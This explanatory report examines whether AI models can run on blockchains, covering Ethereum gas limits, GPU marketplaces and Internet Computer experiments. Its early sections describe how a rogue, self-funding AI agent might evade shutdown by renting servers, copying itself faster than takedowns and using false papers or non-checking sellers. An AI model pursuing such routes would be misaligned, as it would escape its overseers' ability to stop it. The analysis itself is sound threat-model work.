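# Decentralized GPU marketplaces and the limits of on-chain execution for AI workloads

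## What do a blockchain, a GPU marketplace and an AI agent each do?

A blockchain is a record kept in identical copies on many independently owned computers, called nodes. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, also store and run programs. A decentralized GPU marketplace lets independent owners rent out machines with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in artificial intelligence, and uses a blockchain to record the orders or payments. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, a programming environment or a payment service. The marketplaces sell the large amounts of computing that agents need, and a blockchain lets buyers pay sellers without a bank. Whether anyone could stop an agent that rents computing this way depends on how each of these systems works.

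### How a blockchain runs a program

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026), a survey by researchers from universities and blockchain companies, compares a blockchain to a public bulletin board where people can add messages but nobody can remove them. The messages are transactions, and the blockchain's nodes follow a common protocol to agree on their order. A smart contract is a program stored at an address on that board. To use it, somebody sends a transaction that names one of its functions and supplies the inputs.

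*Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a page in Ethereum's documentation, describes how the network handles such a transaction. The sender signs the transaction with a private key and submits it to a node, which checks the signature and the sender's balance and passes the transaction on to other nodes. For each 12-second slot, the protocol randomly picks one validator, a participant who has deposited 32 ether (Ethereum's currency) as security. That validator gathers waiting transactions into a block, executes them, and broadcasts the block. Each of the other nodes executes the same transactions on its own machine and accepts the block only if the outcome matches. Validators then vote on the block. It becomes final once votes representing two thirds of all deposited ether support it, and an attacker would then have to lose at least a third of all deposited ether to reverse it.

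Every node repeats all the work, so adding nodes does not add capacity. *EIP-8025* (von Daniels, 2026), a post for the Ethereum Foundation, describes a trade-off that this repetition also creates. The work of checking a block rises in proportion to the computation inside it, so a chain that permits more computation needs stronger nodes, which fewer people can afford to run. The post proposes that nodes could instead check a short mathematical proof that somebody else executed the block correctly. Engineers were testing such proofs on a trial network in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026), but validators there still executed the transactions themselves.

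The same repetition makes a contract hard to remove. Its code and data exist on every full node, so a court that orders one node's owner to delete them removes only one copy. Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts* explains that no user controls a contract once it is deployed, and that nobody can delete it by default. Blocking access to it is also difficult. A coalition holding a third of the deposited ether could keep blocks from becoming final, but after four voting rounds, about 26 minutes, the protocol starts to drain the deposits of validators who vote against the majority, until the rest can finalize blocks again.

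A contract's author can give up this protection by granting an owner special powers. The sample contract in the same introduction, a cupcake vending machine, lets only its owner refill the stock. If an owner can pause a contract or replace its code, that owner is effectively its operator, and Allen and colleagues note that many projects that call themselves decentralized are not. Contracts cannot fetch data from outside the chain. If each node looked up a price on a website, the answers might differ and the nodes could no longer agree on a result.

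Because every node runs each user's program, the network has to ration computation. Ethereum does this with gas, a unit of computational work. A plain transfer of ether uses 21,000 units, a contract usually uses more, and the sender pays for each unit. *Gas and fees*, another page of the documentation, gives two reasons for this system. The fee makes it expensive to flood the network with junk. The sender must also set a maximum amount of gas for each transaction, which prevents a program with an endless loop, whether accidental or malicious, from hanging every node at once. When a program reaches the maximum, the nodes stop it and undo its changes, but the sender still pays. Ethereum also caps the gas in each transaction and each block, so some computations can't run there no matter how much the sender pays.

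### What a language model computes

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. The model consists mainly of parameters, which are numbers fixed by training and arranged in layers. To produce a token, the computer passes the text through these layers, multiplying each parameter in use by an incoming value and adding the product to a running sum. A token therefore takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter used. Producing output from a trained model in this way is called inference, and *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) bases its model of inference cost on this two-operation rule. The rule leaves out the step that relates the new token to earlier ones, which takes little computation for short texts and more as the text grows.

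The smaller of the two example models is Qwen 2.5 0.5B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen's description lists 0.49 billion parameters in 24 layers, which works out to about 1 billion operations per token. The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download its parameters and run the model.

The large example model is an illustrative open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for any one token. Such models, called mixtures of experts, contain many alternative blocks of parameters and route each token through a few of them. Processing a token therefore takes about 64 billion operations, instead of the 2 trillion it would take to use every parameter. The whole model must still stay in memory, because the next token may need different blocks. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, it takes up 500 GB.

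Its closest real counterpart is Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. The model card in NVIDIA's *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) lists the same two parameter counts, and the programmer Simon Willison reports a 594 GB download in *Kimi K2 Thinking*. There are larger open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

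Counting operations gives only half of the cost, since the computer must also read each parameter from memory before it can multiply it. In Erdil's simplest case, a model on a single device, the slower of the two activities sets the pace:

time per token = max(p × N / B, 2 × N × b / C)

Here N is the number of parameters used, p the bytes per parameter, B the bytes the device reads from memory per second, C the operations it performs per second, and b the number of requests it serves together. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) estimates that an ordinary desktop or server processor performs about 1 trillion operations a second but reads only about 50 GB a second from main memory. For a single request to the large example model, such a processor would have to read 16 GB per token, which takes 0.32 seconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.064 seconds. If it had 500 GB of memory, it would write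 about three tokens a second and spend most of the time waiting for memory. The small example model would run on the same processor at about 200 tokens a second.

GPUs relieve this bottleneck because they have much faster memory beside their arithmetic units. Erdil cites a commercial service that in 2024 ran Llama 3 70B, a model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, at about 150 tokens a second on GPUs. The desktop processor would generate fewer than two a second, even at 4 bits per parameter. A GPU can also serve many requests at once with a single reading of the parameters, so a company with thousands of customers gets far more tokens out of it than a single user who rents it alone.

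Memory size matters as much as memory speed. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, holds 80 GB, so the large example model needs at least seven of them for its parameters alone. GPUs that split the work inside each layer have to exchange partial results about four times per layer, or about 320 times per token for a model with 80 layers. Within one machine, each exchange takes a few microseconds, so the exchanges for one token take about a millisecond in total. Between machines in different cities, where each exchange takes perhaps 20 milliseconds, they would take more than six seconds. Owners can instead give each machine a run of consecutive layers, which needs far fewer exchanges, but the machines then work on a given token in turn instead of all at once. A large model therefore runs faster on GPUs in one place, and those tend to have one owner.

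### Three arrangements called "on-chain AI"

People use "on-chain AI" for systems that differ in who does this arithmetic.

In the strictest sense, on-chain execution means that the blockchain's nodes run the model themselves and agree on the output. The model then becomes as hard to remove as any other contract, but every node has to do all the work. At the speed of the desktop processor above, a 500-token answer from the large example model would take every node in the network 160 seconds, more than 13 of Ethereum's slots. Aerni, Fluck and Becker report in *On-chain LLM inference under instruction budgets, measured live on ICP mainnet* that they ran the small example model on the Internet Computer, a blockchain that accommodates heavier programs and calls its contracts canisters. In one of their tests with a chat model, a group of 13 nodes repeated each computation.

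In a second arrangement, a machine outside the chain runs the inference and the chain checks the result. Allen and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The machine's operator can put up a deposit, which they lose if someone shows that the result is wrong. The machine can contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that hides a running program from the machine's owner and issues a signed statement of what code is running. The operator can also attach a cryptographic proof that takes much less work to verify than repeating the computation. These methods guard against false results, but none of them can provide a result if the owner turns the machine off.

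Most of the commercial activity fits a third description, in which the chain only records an order and a payment. The nodes agree on who paid whom, how much and for which job, but they have no evidence of what the machine did. According to Allen and colleagues, so much work is done off the chain because computation on it can cost several orders of magnitude more than the same work in an ordinary cloud.

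Akash, Golem, Render and Bittensor belong mainly to this last group. Akash records a customer's order, the bids for it and the resulting lease on its own blockchain, while the workload runs on the winning bidder's machine. On Golem, customers and machine owners agree on terms directly and use a blockchain for payment. Render, which began as a service for 3D artists, takes payment for GPU jobs in its own token on the Solana blockchain. Bittensor comes closest to checking work, since some participants score the work of others and the chain pays out tokens according to the scores, but the scoring happens off the chain. On any such network, the provider is the person or company that owns and runs a machine, and the tenant is the customer whose workload runs on it.

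### What an agent needs and who can refuse it

An AI agent rents computing power. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI systems that could pay for their own operation. Such a system would have to pay for inference, outside tools, servers and storage, and transaction fees, plus an allowance for failed attempts. It sustains itself if its expected income covers these costs. An agent can easily hold the money, because whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls its funds, and the wallet requires no proof that the holder is a person.

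Spending the money can be harder, because many sellers verify customers' identities before serving them, a check known as KYC ("know your customer"). An agent has no legal identity, so it would need a person to vouch for it, false papers, or a seller who does not check.

Even when a seller is willing to deal with the agent, whoever runs the server can shut the agent down, however much money it has. Qu and colleagues therefore call the host a choke point. Infrastructure is takedown-resistant if no single person or company can remove or stop it and no authority can order one to. An Ethereum contract without an owner's override comes close. Takedown resistance is different from reliability, since a chain that crashes every month might still have nobody who could switch it off on request. Allen and colleagues point out that reliability varies between blockchains. Bitcoin has run for well over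 a decade without a major outage, while others have failed repeatedly.

An agent might also survive on infrastructure that is easy to take down. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent that rents new servers and copies itself onto them persists as long as new copies appear faster than others remove them. The authorities can order any host to take down its copy, but they have to find all the hosts.

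A rogue agent is an AI agent that acts outside the control of its developer and any responsible operator. Some rogue agents are also self-supporting agents, as Qu and colleagues use the term, but not all are, since a rogue agent may earn nothing and run on stolen computing power. A self-supporting agent may also remain under its developer's control if they share a wallet, because the developer can withdraw the funds it needs to run. Allen and colleagues name unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI with decentralized networks.

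How realistic that danger is depends on a difference between the agent's wallet and its model. The wallet is an entry in a record that thousands of nodes keep, and the contract that handles the agent's money may also have no operator on whom a court could serve an order. The model is hundreds of gigabytes of parameters in the memory of particular GPUs, in a building where somebody pays for the electricity. This raises the question of whether the contract's immunity extends to the computing that an agent rents through it, which runs on a provider's machine.

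## Why can a language model not run inside an Ethereum contract?

Ethereum's rules allow a language model to be written as a contract, which would be as hard to remove as any other, but running it would take too much arithmetic. Under the gas limits of December 2026, the small example model would fill every block for 13 minutes to produce one token, and the large one would fill every block for 14 hours.

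### The limits and the Glamsterdam upgrade

Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, and each block can use up to about 60 million gas. The limit was 30 million at the start of 2025, and the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Priorities Update for 2026* (2026) describes the doubling as the first significant increase since 2021.

Ethereum also caps the gas each transaction can use. The Fusaka upgrade, which took effect on 3 December 2025, set this cap at 2^24 gas, or about 16.78 million, because a single transaction could previously use up a whole block. That let attackers clog the network and hindered running transactions in parallel (Wahrstätter, 2025, *Fusaka Update*).

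The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, would allow much larger blocks. According to *Glamsterdam*, a page on Ethereum's website, the upgrade extends the time for spreading a block's contents across the network from 2 seconds to about 9. It also attaches to each block a list of the data that its transactions touch, so that nodes can fetch the data early and process unrelated transactions in parallel. A third change raises the price of storing new data. *Soldøgn Interop Recap* (Beiko, 2026) reports that about 100 developers tested these changes together in Svalbard in spring 2026 and settled on 200 million gas as a credible minimum for the block limit after the upgrade. Validators, not the upgrade, set the limit, and they can change it by only about a thousandth per block, so raising it from 60 to 200 million would take about four hours, according to the fee simulation *From 60M to 200M*.

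In February 2026 the Ethereum Foundation aimed to launch the Glamsterdam upgrade in the first half of the year. The upgrade reached Sepolia, a public test network, on 6 October, and developers scheduled it for a second test network, Hoodi, on 26 October. Four days before the Hoodi launch, they postponed it to investigate how the new storage prices would affect existing contracts. The security firm ChainSecurity had found projects that the new prices would make vulnerable. *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that developers decided on 26 November to go ahead without changing the upgrade. Of ChainSecurity's 200 findings, 24 require contract owners to upgrade or replace their contracts, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sets Dec. 15 Hoodi Test After Glamsterdam Review Finds 200 Issues* (2026). Hoodi is due to upgrade on 15 December, when its gas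 limit will also rise to 200 million, but there is no date yet for the main network.

### The gas needed for one token

The official specification, the Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) Gas*, charges 3 gas for an addition and 5 for a multiplication, and Glamsterdam leaves both prices alone. A language model performs about one of each per parameter used, so with N parameters:

gas per token = N × (5 + 3)

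For the small example model, with N at 0.5 billion, this comes to 4 billion gas per token, or 67 full blocks. A 500-token answer would use the entire network's capacity for more than four and a half days. The large example model, which uses 32 billion parameters per token, needs 256 billion gas, or about 4,270 blocks. Because gas is also capped per transaction, one token of the small model would take at least 239 transactions. Ethereum erases a program's working memory when a transaction ends, so each transaction would have to save its partial results in permanent storage for the next one.

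The formula leaves out the work of fetching numbers and running loops. *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* includes this work in its gas count for one multiply-and-add step. Reading the weight (a parameter that multiplies an input) from storage costs 100 gas, fetching the input 3, the multiplication 5, a division that rescales the result 5, the addition 3 and the loop about 8, for a total of 124. This total is optimistic for a language model, because the 100-gas price applies only to data that the same transaction has already read. A first reading costs 2,100 gas, and a language model reads most of its weights once per token. A programmer could avoid most of this expense by storing the weights in the code of other contracts and copying them into memory in bulk, for roughly 0.2 gas per byte.

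Packing reduces the count further. Ethereum's instructions work on 256-bit integers, but a model's weights can be as small as 8 or even 4 bits. A programmer can divide a 256-bit word into eight 32-bit fields, place an 8-bit weight in each, and multiply the whole word by one 8-bit input. Each product is at most 16 bits, so a field can hold the sum of tens of thousands of products before it overflows into the next. One multiplication and one addition then handle eight weights, at an average of 1 gas per weight. Narrower fields might fit a dozen weights. In practice, separating the packed numbers and moving them around would use up part of the saving, at 3 gas for most such steps.

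The table gives the time for one token under these assumptions, if the model had every block to itself.

| Gas per parameter used | Gas per block | Small example model | Large example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (bare arithmetic) | 60 million | 67 blocks, 13 minutes | 4,267 blocks, 14 hours |
| 8 (bare arithmetic) | 200 million | 20 blocks, 4 minutes | 1,280 blocks, 4.3 hours |
| 124 (with loading and loops) | 60 million | 1,033 blocks, 3.4 hours | 66,133 blocks, 9.2 days |
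| 1 (ideal packing) | 60 million | 8.3 blocks, 100 seconds | 533 blocks, 1.8 hours |
| 1 (ideal packing) | 200 million | 2.5 blocks, 30 seconds | 160 blocks, 32 minutes |

With ideal packing and the higher limit, generating a 500-token answer would take a little over four hours with the small model and 11 days with the large one, assuming nobody else used Ethereum during that time.

The price depends heavily on the day. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* gives a median of 0.062 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas on 26 November 2026, with ether at $1,692. At 8 gas per parameter, a token from the small model would cost about a quarter of an ether, or $420, and one from the large model about $27,000. A week later, during a fall in the market, the price ticker on Basis Desk's *Ethereum Devs Set Glamsterdam Hoodi Fork for Dec. 15* (2026) showed 6.7 gwei. That would raise the two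 prices to about $42,000 and $2.7 million.

Nobody could buy that much gas at either price, because the purchase would drive up the fee. The protocol raises the base fee, the minimum price per unit of gas, whenever a block is more than half full, and by 12.5 percent when it is completely full. After 67 consecutive full blocks, the fee would be more than 2,000 times its starting level. Starting from 0.062 gwei, the small model's token would cost about 77 ether, or $130,000. The large model's token could never be finished, because after about 190 full blocks, or 38 minutes, the bill would exceed the roughly 120 million ether in existence. A buyer could fill each block only halfway to keep the fee steady, but the work would then take twice as long, and any other user's transaction would push the fee up.

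### The gas needed to store the parameters

Before a contract could run a model, someone would have to store the model's parameters on the chain. Storing them as contract code uses the least gas, at 200 per byte. Ordinary contract storage uses 20,000 gas for each new 32-byte slot, about three times as much per byte. At 8 bits per parameter, the small example model takes up 0.5 GB, so storing it as code would use 100 billion gas and fill every block for 5.6 hours. The large example model, at 500 GB, would use 100 trillion gas and fill every block for 231 days.

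Ethereum also limits the code of a single contract to 24,576 bytes. The small model would therefore need about 20,000 contracts, and the large one about 20 million. That is tedious but possible, since one contract can read another's code.

Glamsterdam would make room for more computation but make storage harder. It would raise the price of new permanent data to 1,530 gas per byte, more than seven times the present price for code, while raising the block gas limit to only 3.3 times its present level. Storing the small model would then take 12.8 hours of full blocks instead of 5.6, and storing the large one would take 531 days instead of 231. Developers want the higher price because full nodes have to keep this data indefinitely. The new price is meant to hold the growth of Ethereum's database to 120 GiB a year, and the large model would use almost four years of that allowance.

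### Why a higher gas limit helps little

A multiply-and-add step uses 8 gas, so a block of 60 million gas has room for 7.5 million steps. Each step is two arithmetic operations, and Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so the whole network can perform about 1.25 million operations a second. An ordinary desktop processor performs about 1 trillion a second, or 800,000 times as many.

Part of the gap comes from how nodes run contracts. They usually interpret instructions one at a time, and each instruction handles 256-bit numbers, far larger than a language model needs. Another part is a safety margin, because the limit has to be low enough that the slowest of several competing node programs can process the most burdensome block an attacker could construct, on a machine that people can afford to keep at home. Beiko says the developers in Svalbard worked on the slowest cases first because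 those determine how high the limit can go.

Ethereum could narrow the gap with a built-in function for matrix multiplication. It already has built-in functions, called precompiles, for hashing and elliptic-curve cryptography, but its specification lists none for matrices. Precompiles run as ordinary machine code and cost much less gas than the same calculation written as a contract. With one for matrices, the desktop processor could produce about 1,800 tokens of the small model in the 9 seconds that Glamsterdam allows for a block's contents, so the obstacle for small models is partly a design choice. For the large model, each node would need 500 GB of memory, and the processor would produce fewer than 30 tokens in those 9 seconds if it did nothing else. The Internet Computer, where Aerni and colleagues ran the small example model, makes a different trade-off by using small groups of powerful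 nodes. Checking proofs instead of re-running blocks, as von Daniels proposes, would also ease these limits.

Without changes of that kind, only a higher gas limit could close the gap. Ethereum would need a limit of 256 billion gas, about 4,270 times the present one, to generate one token per block with the large model, or five tokens a minute. If the limit doubled every year, as it did in 2025, reaching that level would take 12 years.

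Solana is faster than Ethereum, but it also limits how much computation a program can do. Solana measures computation in compute units, roughly one per basic instruction. In 2025 it allowed 1.4 million units per transaction and 60 million per block, with a block about every 0.4 seconds. If each parameter took only one multiplication and one addition, the small example model would need 1 billion units per token. That would take more than 700 transactions and use Solana's entire capacity for about 7 seconds. A token from the large model would use it for about 7 minutes. Solana's speed depends partly on validators running powerful servers in data centres.

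### Arithmetic that every node can repeat

Giving every node a GPU would provide the missing speed, but the nodes might then compute different answers. Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest after each step, so the order of the steps can affect the result. On a typical computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of arithmetic units and combines the partial sums in an order that can depend on the chip, the software version and how many requests the GPU is serving.

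A rounding difference in the last digit rarely matters for a chatbot, but on a blockchain it is enough to make honest nodes reject each other's blocks. If two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can also change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may then differ.

Integers avoid the problem, because their sum is the same in any order as long as no number becomes too large for the space allotted to it. Ethereum has no floating-point instructions, so models built for it have to be converted to integers anyway. Alhaidari and colleagues multiplied their models' weights by a large constant, rounded them, and used Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, to prove that the contract and its off-chain version give identical results for every possible input. GPUs can do integer arithmetic too. A network could therefore agree on an integer version of a language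 model, but it would have to specify every step exactly, including the exponentials that a model uses to turn scores into probabilities.

### The models that have run in contracts

The neural networks that programmers have put into Ethereum-style contracts are tiny by comparison. Li, Vott and Krishnamachari (2024), in *ML2SC*, built a tool that translates simple networks from PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, into Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language. They trained networks of one to three layers to predict heart attacks from 30 measurements and tested them on 50 records. The contracts were exactly as accurate as the originals. They also fitted a formula to the gas that classification used:

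gas = 3,800,106 + 106,514 × t + 22,808 × (t − i) + 103,247 × (w − 1) + 28,033

Here t is the number of connections in the network, i is the number that start at the inputs, and w is the number of layers. The smallest network, a single neuron with 30 connections, uses about 7 million gas. This appears to cover classifying all 50 records, which would make it about 140,000 gas per record and 2,130 per connection. At that rate, one token from the small example model would fill every block for two and a half days. Much of the gas goes to a software library that emulates decimal numbers to 18 places, far more precision than a language model needs.

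Sham, Chakraborty and Sural (2025), in *Generation of Optimized Solidity Code for Machine Learning Models Using LLMs*, used GPT-4 to translate a neural network into a contract. The network recognizes handwritten digits and has 784 inputs, a middle layer of four neurons and ten outputs, or about 3,200 parameters in all. Uploading those parameters took 73.7 million gas, more than fits in a block today, because the contract stored each one in its own slot. On 1,000 test images, the original network was right 86.0 percent of the time and the contract 81.1 percent. Sham and colleagues blame the contract's decimal arithmetic. That explanation is doubtful, since Li and colleagues lost no accuracy with the same arithmetic library, and Sham and colleagues lost no correct answers when they rounded the weights to two decimal places in a smaller test. GPT-4 may have made a mistake in the translation.

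*ParaMind* (2025), an ETHGlobal hackathon project, describes another digit classifier. It ran on a development network of Arcology, a blockchain built for parallel processing, and was right more than 90 percent of the time. Its maker had each transaction multiply one weight by one input to avoid running out of gas, and concluded that models as complex as ChatGPT could in theory run entirely on-chain this way. Splitting the work gets around the limit per transaction, but it leaves the total computation unchanged and adds a fixed gas charge for each transaction. On Ethereum that charge is 21,000 gas, so generating a single token with the small example model this way would fill every block for 24 days.

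The attack detector that Alhaidari and colleagues built is better suited to running on-chain. It protects decentralized finance, the lending and trading services that run as contracts, by checking each transaction before it goes through, using data such as the amount sent, the gas price and the length of the message. Alhaidari and colleagues developed it with 402 transactions from 298 real attacks. Their simplest models use 57,603 gas per decision, and the largest network whose gas use they highlight uses 506,397, about 3 percent of the limit for one transaction. One network caught more than 97 percent of attacks that were new to it. Its overall F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms, was 82 percent, which implies that about three in ten of its alarms were false. Running the detector on-chain makes sense because the contract can block a suspicious transaction immediately, and each decision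 takes at most a few thousand arithmetic steps.

Both this detector and the digit classifier by Sham and colleagues can also run without any gas. Anyone can make a view call, which asks a single node to execute a contract's code and return the answer without recording a transaction, and the cap of 16.78 million gas does not apply. The other nodes do not repeat the computation or agree on its result, so the user has to trust that node or run their own. The parameters remain on the chain, where nobody can delete them, but the computation happens on one machine, whose owner can refuse the request.

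## How large a model has run on a blockchain?

The largest language model known to have run on a blockchain's own nodes has 3.9 billion parameters, about eight times as many as the small example model. Aerni and colleagues ran it on the Internet Computer, where 13 nodes each performed the whole calculation and agreed on the output. By their formula, it generates about five tokens per request, or one token every four seconds.

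Models on other blockchains are much smaller. pkgstats' *solana llm* describes a game on Solana in which players pay to prompt a story-writing model and win the pot if it produces the word "magic". The model has 1 million parameters and needs about 191 transactions per token.

### The instruction budget

The Internet Computer, which the Swiss foundation DFINITY develops, divides its nodes into groups called subnets. Each subnet is its own blockchain, and its nodes run only that subnet's canisters. Adding a subnet therefore adds capacity, unlike adding nodes to Ethereum.

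Canisters consist of WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that ordinary processors run efficiently. Every node in the subnet executes each update call, which is a request that can change a canister's data. The Internet Computer's *Resource limits* lists a maximum of 40 billion instructions per update call, enough for about 6,000 times as much model arithmetic as one Ethereum transaction. Calls can be this long because the nodes can pause them. The nodes execute at most 7 billion of a call's instructions per round, so a call of maximum length takes at least six rounds. At the network's target of 2 billion instructions a second, it takes about 20 seconds.

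Aerni and colleagues found that a simple formula predicts how much text a model can write within this budget:

tokens per call ≈ B / (α × 2P)

B is the instruction budget, P is the number of parameters, and α is the number of instructions the software uses for each of a token's 2P arithmetic operations. Memory speed, which determines how fast a GPU produces tokens for a single user, is not in the formula because the network counts instructions, not seconds.

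Across 11 models from 8 families, α was about 1.53. The formula was tested by repeatedly leaving out one type of model, fitting α to the others and predicting the result for the missing type. The predictions were off by 7.7 percent on average. For the small example model, the formula gives 40 billion / (1.53 × 1 billion), or about 26 tokens per call, compared with a measured 29.

Conversations add overhead because the canister has to save and reload the model's cache between calls. The cache holds the intermediate results for the text so far. The overhead grows in proportion to the cache's size, so developers can plan for it. A ten-turn chat ran this way on 13 nodes.

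### Faster software and simpler weights

The 29 tokens per call depended on up-to-date software. With the same model file and budget, an existing program called llama_cpp_canister generated only 10. It is a version of llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running language models. The maintainer of llama_cpp_canister read the study and found the cause of the gap in less than an hour. The program contained an old copy of llama.cpp that could not multiply 8-bit numbers with WebAssembly's SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once, so it multiplied them one at a time. After updating the copy, the maintainer measured 28 tokens per call on the live network, which is good evidence for the result because it comes from the developer of the slower program. Aerni and colleagues agreed that the gain came from the newer llama.cpp, not from their own code.

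The multiplication code matters so much because matrix multiplication accounts for nearly all the cost. The study put its share at 98.7 percent, but that figure came from a single small model, Pythia-70M. The researchers later published measurements for five more configurations. The share was between 95.6 and 98.5 percent for transformers, the standard design for language models, and 75 percent for Mamba-370M, which has a different design. Aerni and colleagues prove that skipping individual weights that equal zero increases the cost in the integer code they measured.

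Simpler weights do help. In a ternary model, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, so it fits in 2 bits, and multiplying by it means adding, subtracting or skipping a number. Aerni and colleagues wrote their own code for such weights and ran two TriLM models, which were trained to be ternary, with 560 million and 3.9 billion parameters. α fell to about 1.00 for both. The outputs were identical byte for byte on a local test copy, the 13-node Swiss Subnet and a standard subnet, so rounding differences did not keep the nodes from agreeing.

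The table shows what these figures mean for a 500-token answer, at 2 billion instructions a second and with no delay between calls.

| Model | Tokens per call | Time for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Small example model, older software | 10 (measured) | 17 minutes |
| Small example model, newer software | 28 to 29 (measured) | 6 minutes |
| TriLM, 3.9 billion parameters | 5 (from the formula) | 33 minutes |
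| Large example model | 0.4 (from the formula) | 7 hours |

A subnet can execute update calls for only four canisters at once. If all four ran the small example model, the 13 servers together would generate fewer than six tokens a second, while one desktop processor could generate about 200.

### Memory limits

According to the formula, a model of up to 13 billion parameters can write at least one token per call, but memory limits the model to a smaller size. A canister has 4 GiB of working memory, or 6 GiB in a newer 64-bit version, and a 13-billion-parameter model takes up slightly more than 6 GiB at 4 bits per parameter. Aerni and colleagues likewise report that developers reach the limits on working memory, and on how much memory a call may access, before they use up the instruction budget.

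A model that generates less than one token per call can still run, because a canister can spread the work for one token over several calls. *Walsh*, another project on the Internet Computer, does this by running a few layers at a time, for example eight. The large example model uses 32 billion parameters per token, which takes about 98 billion instructions, or three calls.

The model's 500 GB of parameters would not fit in a canister's working memory but would just fit in its stable memory, which is slower and holds up to 500 GiB. A call can read only 2 GiB from stable memory, so reading the 16 GB of parameters required for each token would take at least eight calls, although the arithmetic would take only three. Developers could instead divide the parameters among the working memories of about 80 canisters on one subnet, but the arithmetic would still take 49 seconds per token if the canisters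 ran one after another.

### What an agent could do with these models

Aerni and colleagues consider model quality, more than speed, to be the main constraint today. Ternary weights allow a larger model to fit, but the 3.9-billion-parameter model is at best about as capable as an ordinary model of that size. *Spectra 1.1* (2025), a paper on the TriLM family, cites earlier findings that ternary models perform comparably to ordinary ones once they are large enough.

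Developers have found uses for even smaller models. In the forum thread *Llama.cpp on the Internet Computer*, the maintainer of llama_cpp_canister reports that the small example model runs smoothly in the funnAI application, and argues that careful prompting already makes "useful, targeted AI agents" possible. Such a model can categorize messages, find the amount on an invoice or answer a short question. It is much less dependable at planning a long task, choosing among tools and detecting its own mistakes.

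An agent also has to process a long prompt before it writes anything, because the prompt contains instructions, tool descriptions and the results of earlier steps. In the maintainer's earlier tests, Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.24 billion parameters, processed five prompt tokens per call. At that rate, a 1,000-token prompt would take more than an hour. Newer software would probably shorten the wait, but many agents use prompts several times as long.

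Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are slower still. The developers asked a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.78 billion parameters "What is 1+1?" and allowed up to 512 tokens for the reply. The most compressed version wrote two tokens per call, so a 512-token reply would take 85 minutes.

Search suits the Internet Computer better. Aerni and colleagues ran EmbeddingGemma-300M, which turns text into lists of numbers that a program can compare to find passages with similar meanings. It processed about 126 tokens per call, because the software can load a weight once and apply it to many tokens. A canister could index a 500-word page in about two minutes. An agent could therefore keep a searchable memory on-chain even if its main language model had to run elsewhere.

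### Canisters that use a model elsewhere

Canisters can also get answers from larger models without running them. DFINITY's *Introducing the LLM Canister* describes a canister that queues prompts for "AI workers", separate machines that run the model and return the reply. At launch, DFINITY controlled the canister and managed the workers. The docs.rs page for the service's programming library, *ic-llm 1.1.0*, lists Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 4 Scout, all larger than the 3.9-billion-parameter TriLM.

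The Internet Computer's *AI inference* describes this service as running "Onchain (ICP nodes)", which is misleading. If a subnet's nodes ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a canister, they would produce fewer than two tokens per call. The longest reply the service permits, 1,000 tokens, would take more than three hours, far too slow for the chatbots the same page gives as examples. In *Llama.cpp on the Internet Computer*, the maintainer says the model runs off-chain at an unknown location. A canister that depends on the workers loses its model if whoever runs them shuts them down.

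### Who can remove a canister

A canister is easier to take down than an Ethereum contract because each subnet has so few nodes. The Internet Computer's *Subnet Types Reference* lists 13 nodes for a standard subnet and just over 30 for one intended for financial applications, where computation costs about two and a half times as much. More than two thirds of a subnet's nodes must agree, so if five of the 13 went offline, every canister on the subnet would stop until the network replaced or restored those nodes. *Introducing the Swiss Subnet* describes a plan to place all 13 of that subnet's nodes in Switzerland and Liechtenstein. The authorities of those two countries could together reach every copy of a canister on it.

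The owners of the nodes are easy to find. The Internet Computer's *Node Provider Self-declaration* (2026) requires applicants to publish their name, location and proof of identity, such as an extract from a commercial register. Holders of the network's token then vote on whether to admit them. Staff or volunteers check the documents for completeness but not accuracy. The network is not currently admitting new owners, so an agent's supporters could not simply add their own nodes.

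Token holders can also vote to remove a canister through the Network Nervous System, the body that governs the Internet Computer, and the network carries out their decisions automatically. The Internet Computer's *NNS proposal types* lists proposals to uninstall a canister's code, remove nodes from a subnet and revoke an owner's registration. A large enough vote can therefore remove a canister even if its creator has given up control of it.

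Voters came close to using this power in December 2021, after someone uploaded a version of Super Mario 64 to a canister. DFINITY's *Nintendo Incident* explains that a Nintendo bot traced the game to a data centre with a boundary node, one of the machines that pass web traffic to the subnets. The node's owner received a copyright notice and contacted DFINITY. DFINITY's *Upcoming proposal and discussion on content moderation* announced a proposal to remove the canister within hours and said the foundation planned to abstain. One participant in the discussion reported an early count of 5.2 million in voting power for removal and 6,200 against. Another warned that most voters follow the foundation.

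The creator then removed the canister, which made the vote moot, according to *Should We Use the Internet Computer's Governance System to Purge Canisters* (2021). The case shows that a legal complaint can quickly lead to a removal vote, but not whether voters would have removed the canister if the creator had refused to. The same article argues that voters cannot tell whether a canister infringes someone's rights, so a false complaint could get a lawful canister removed.

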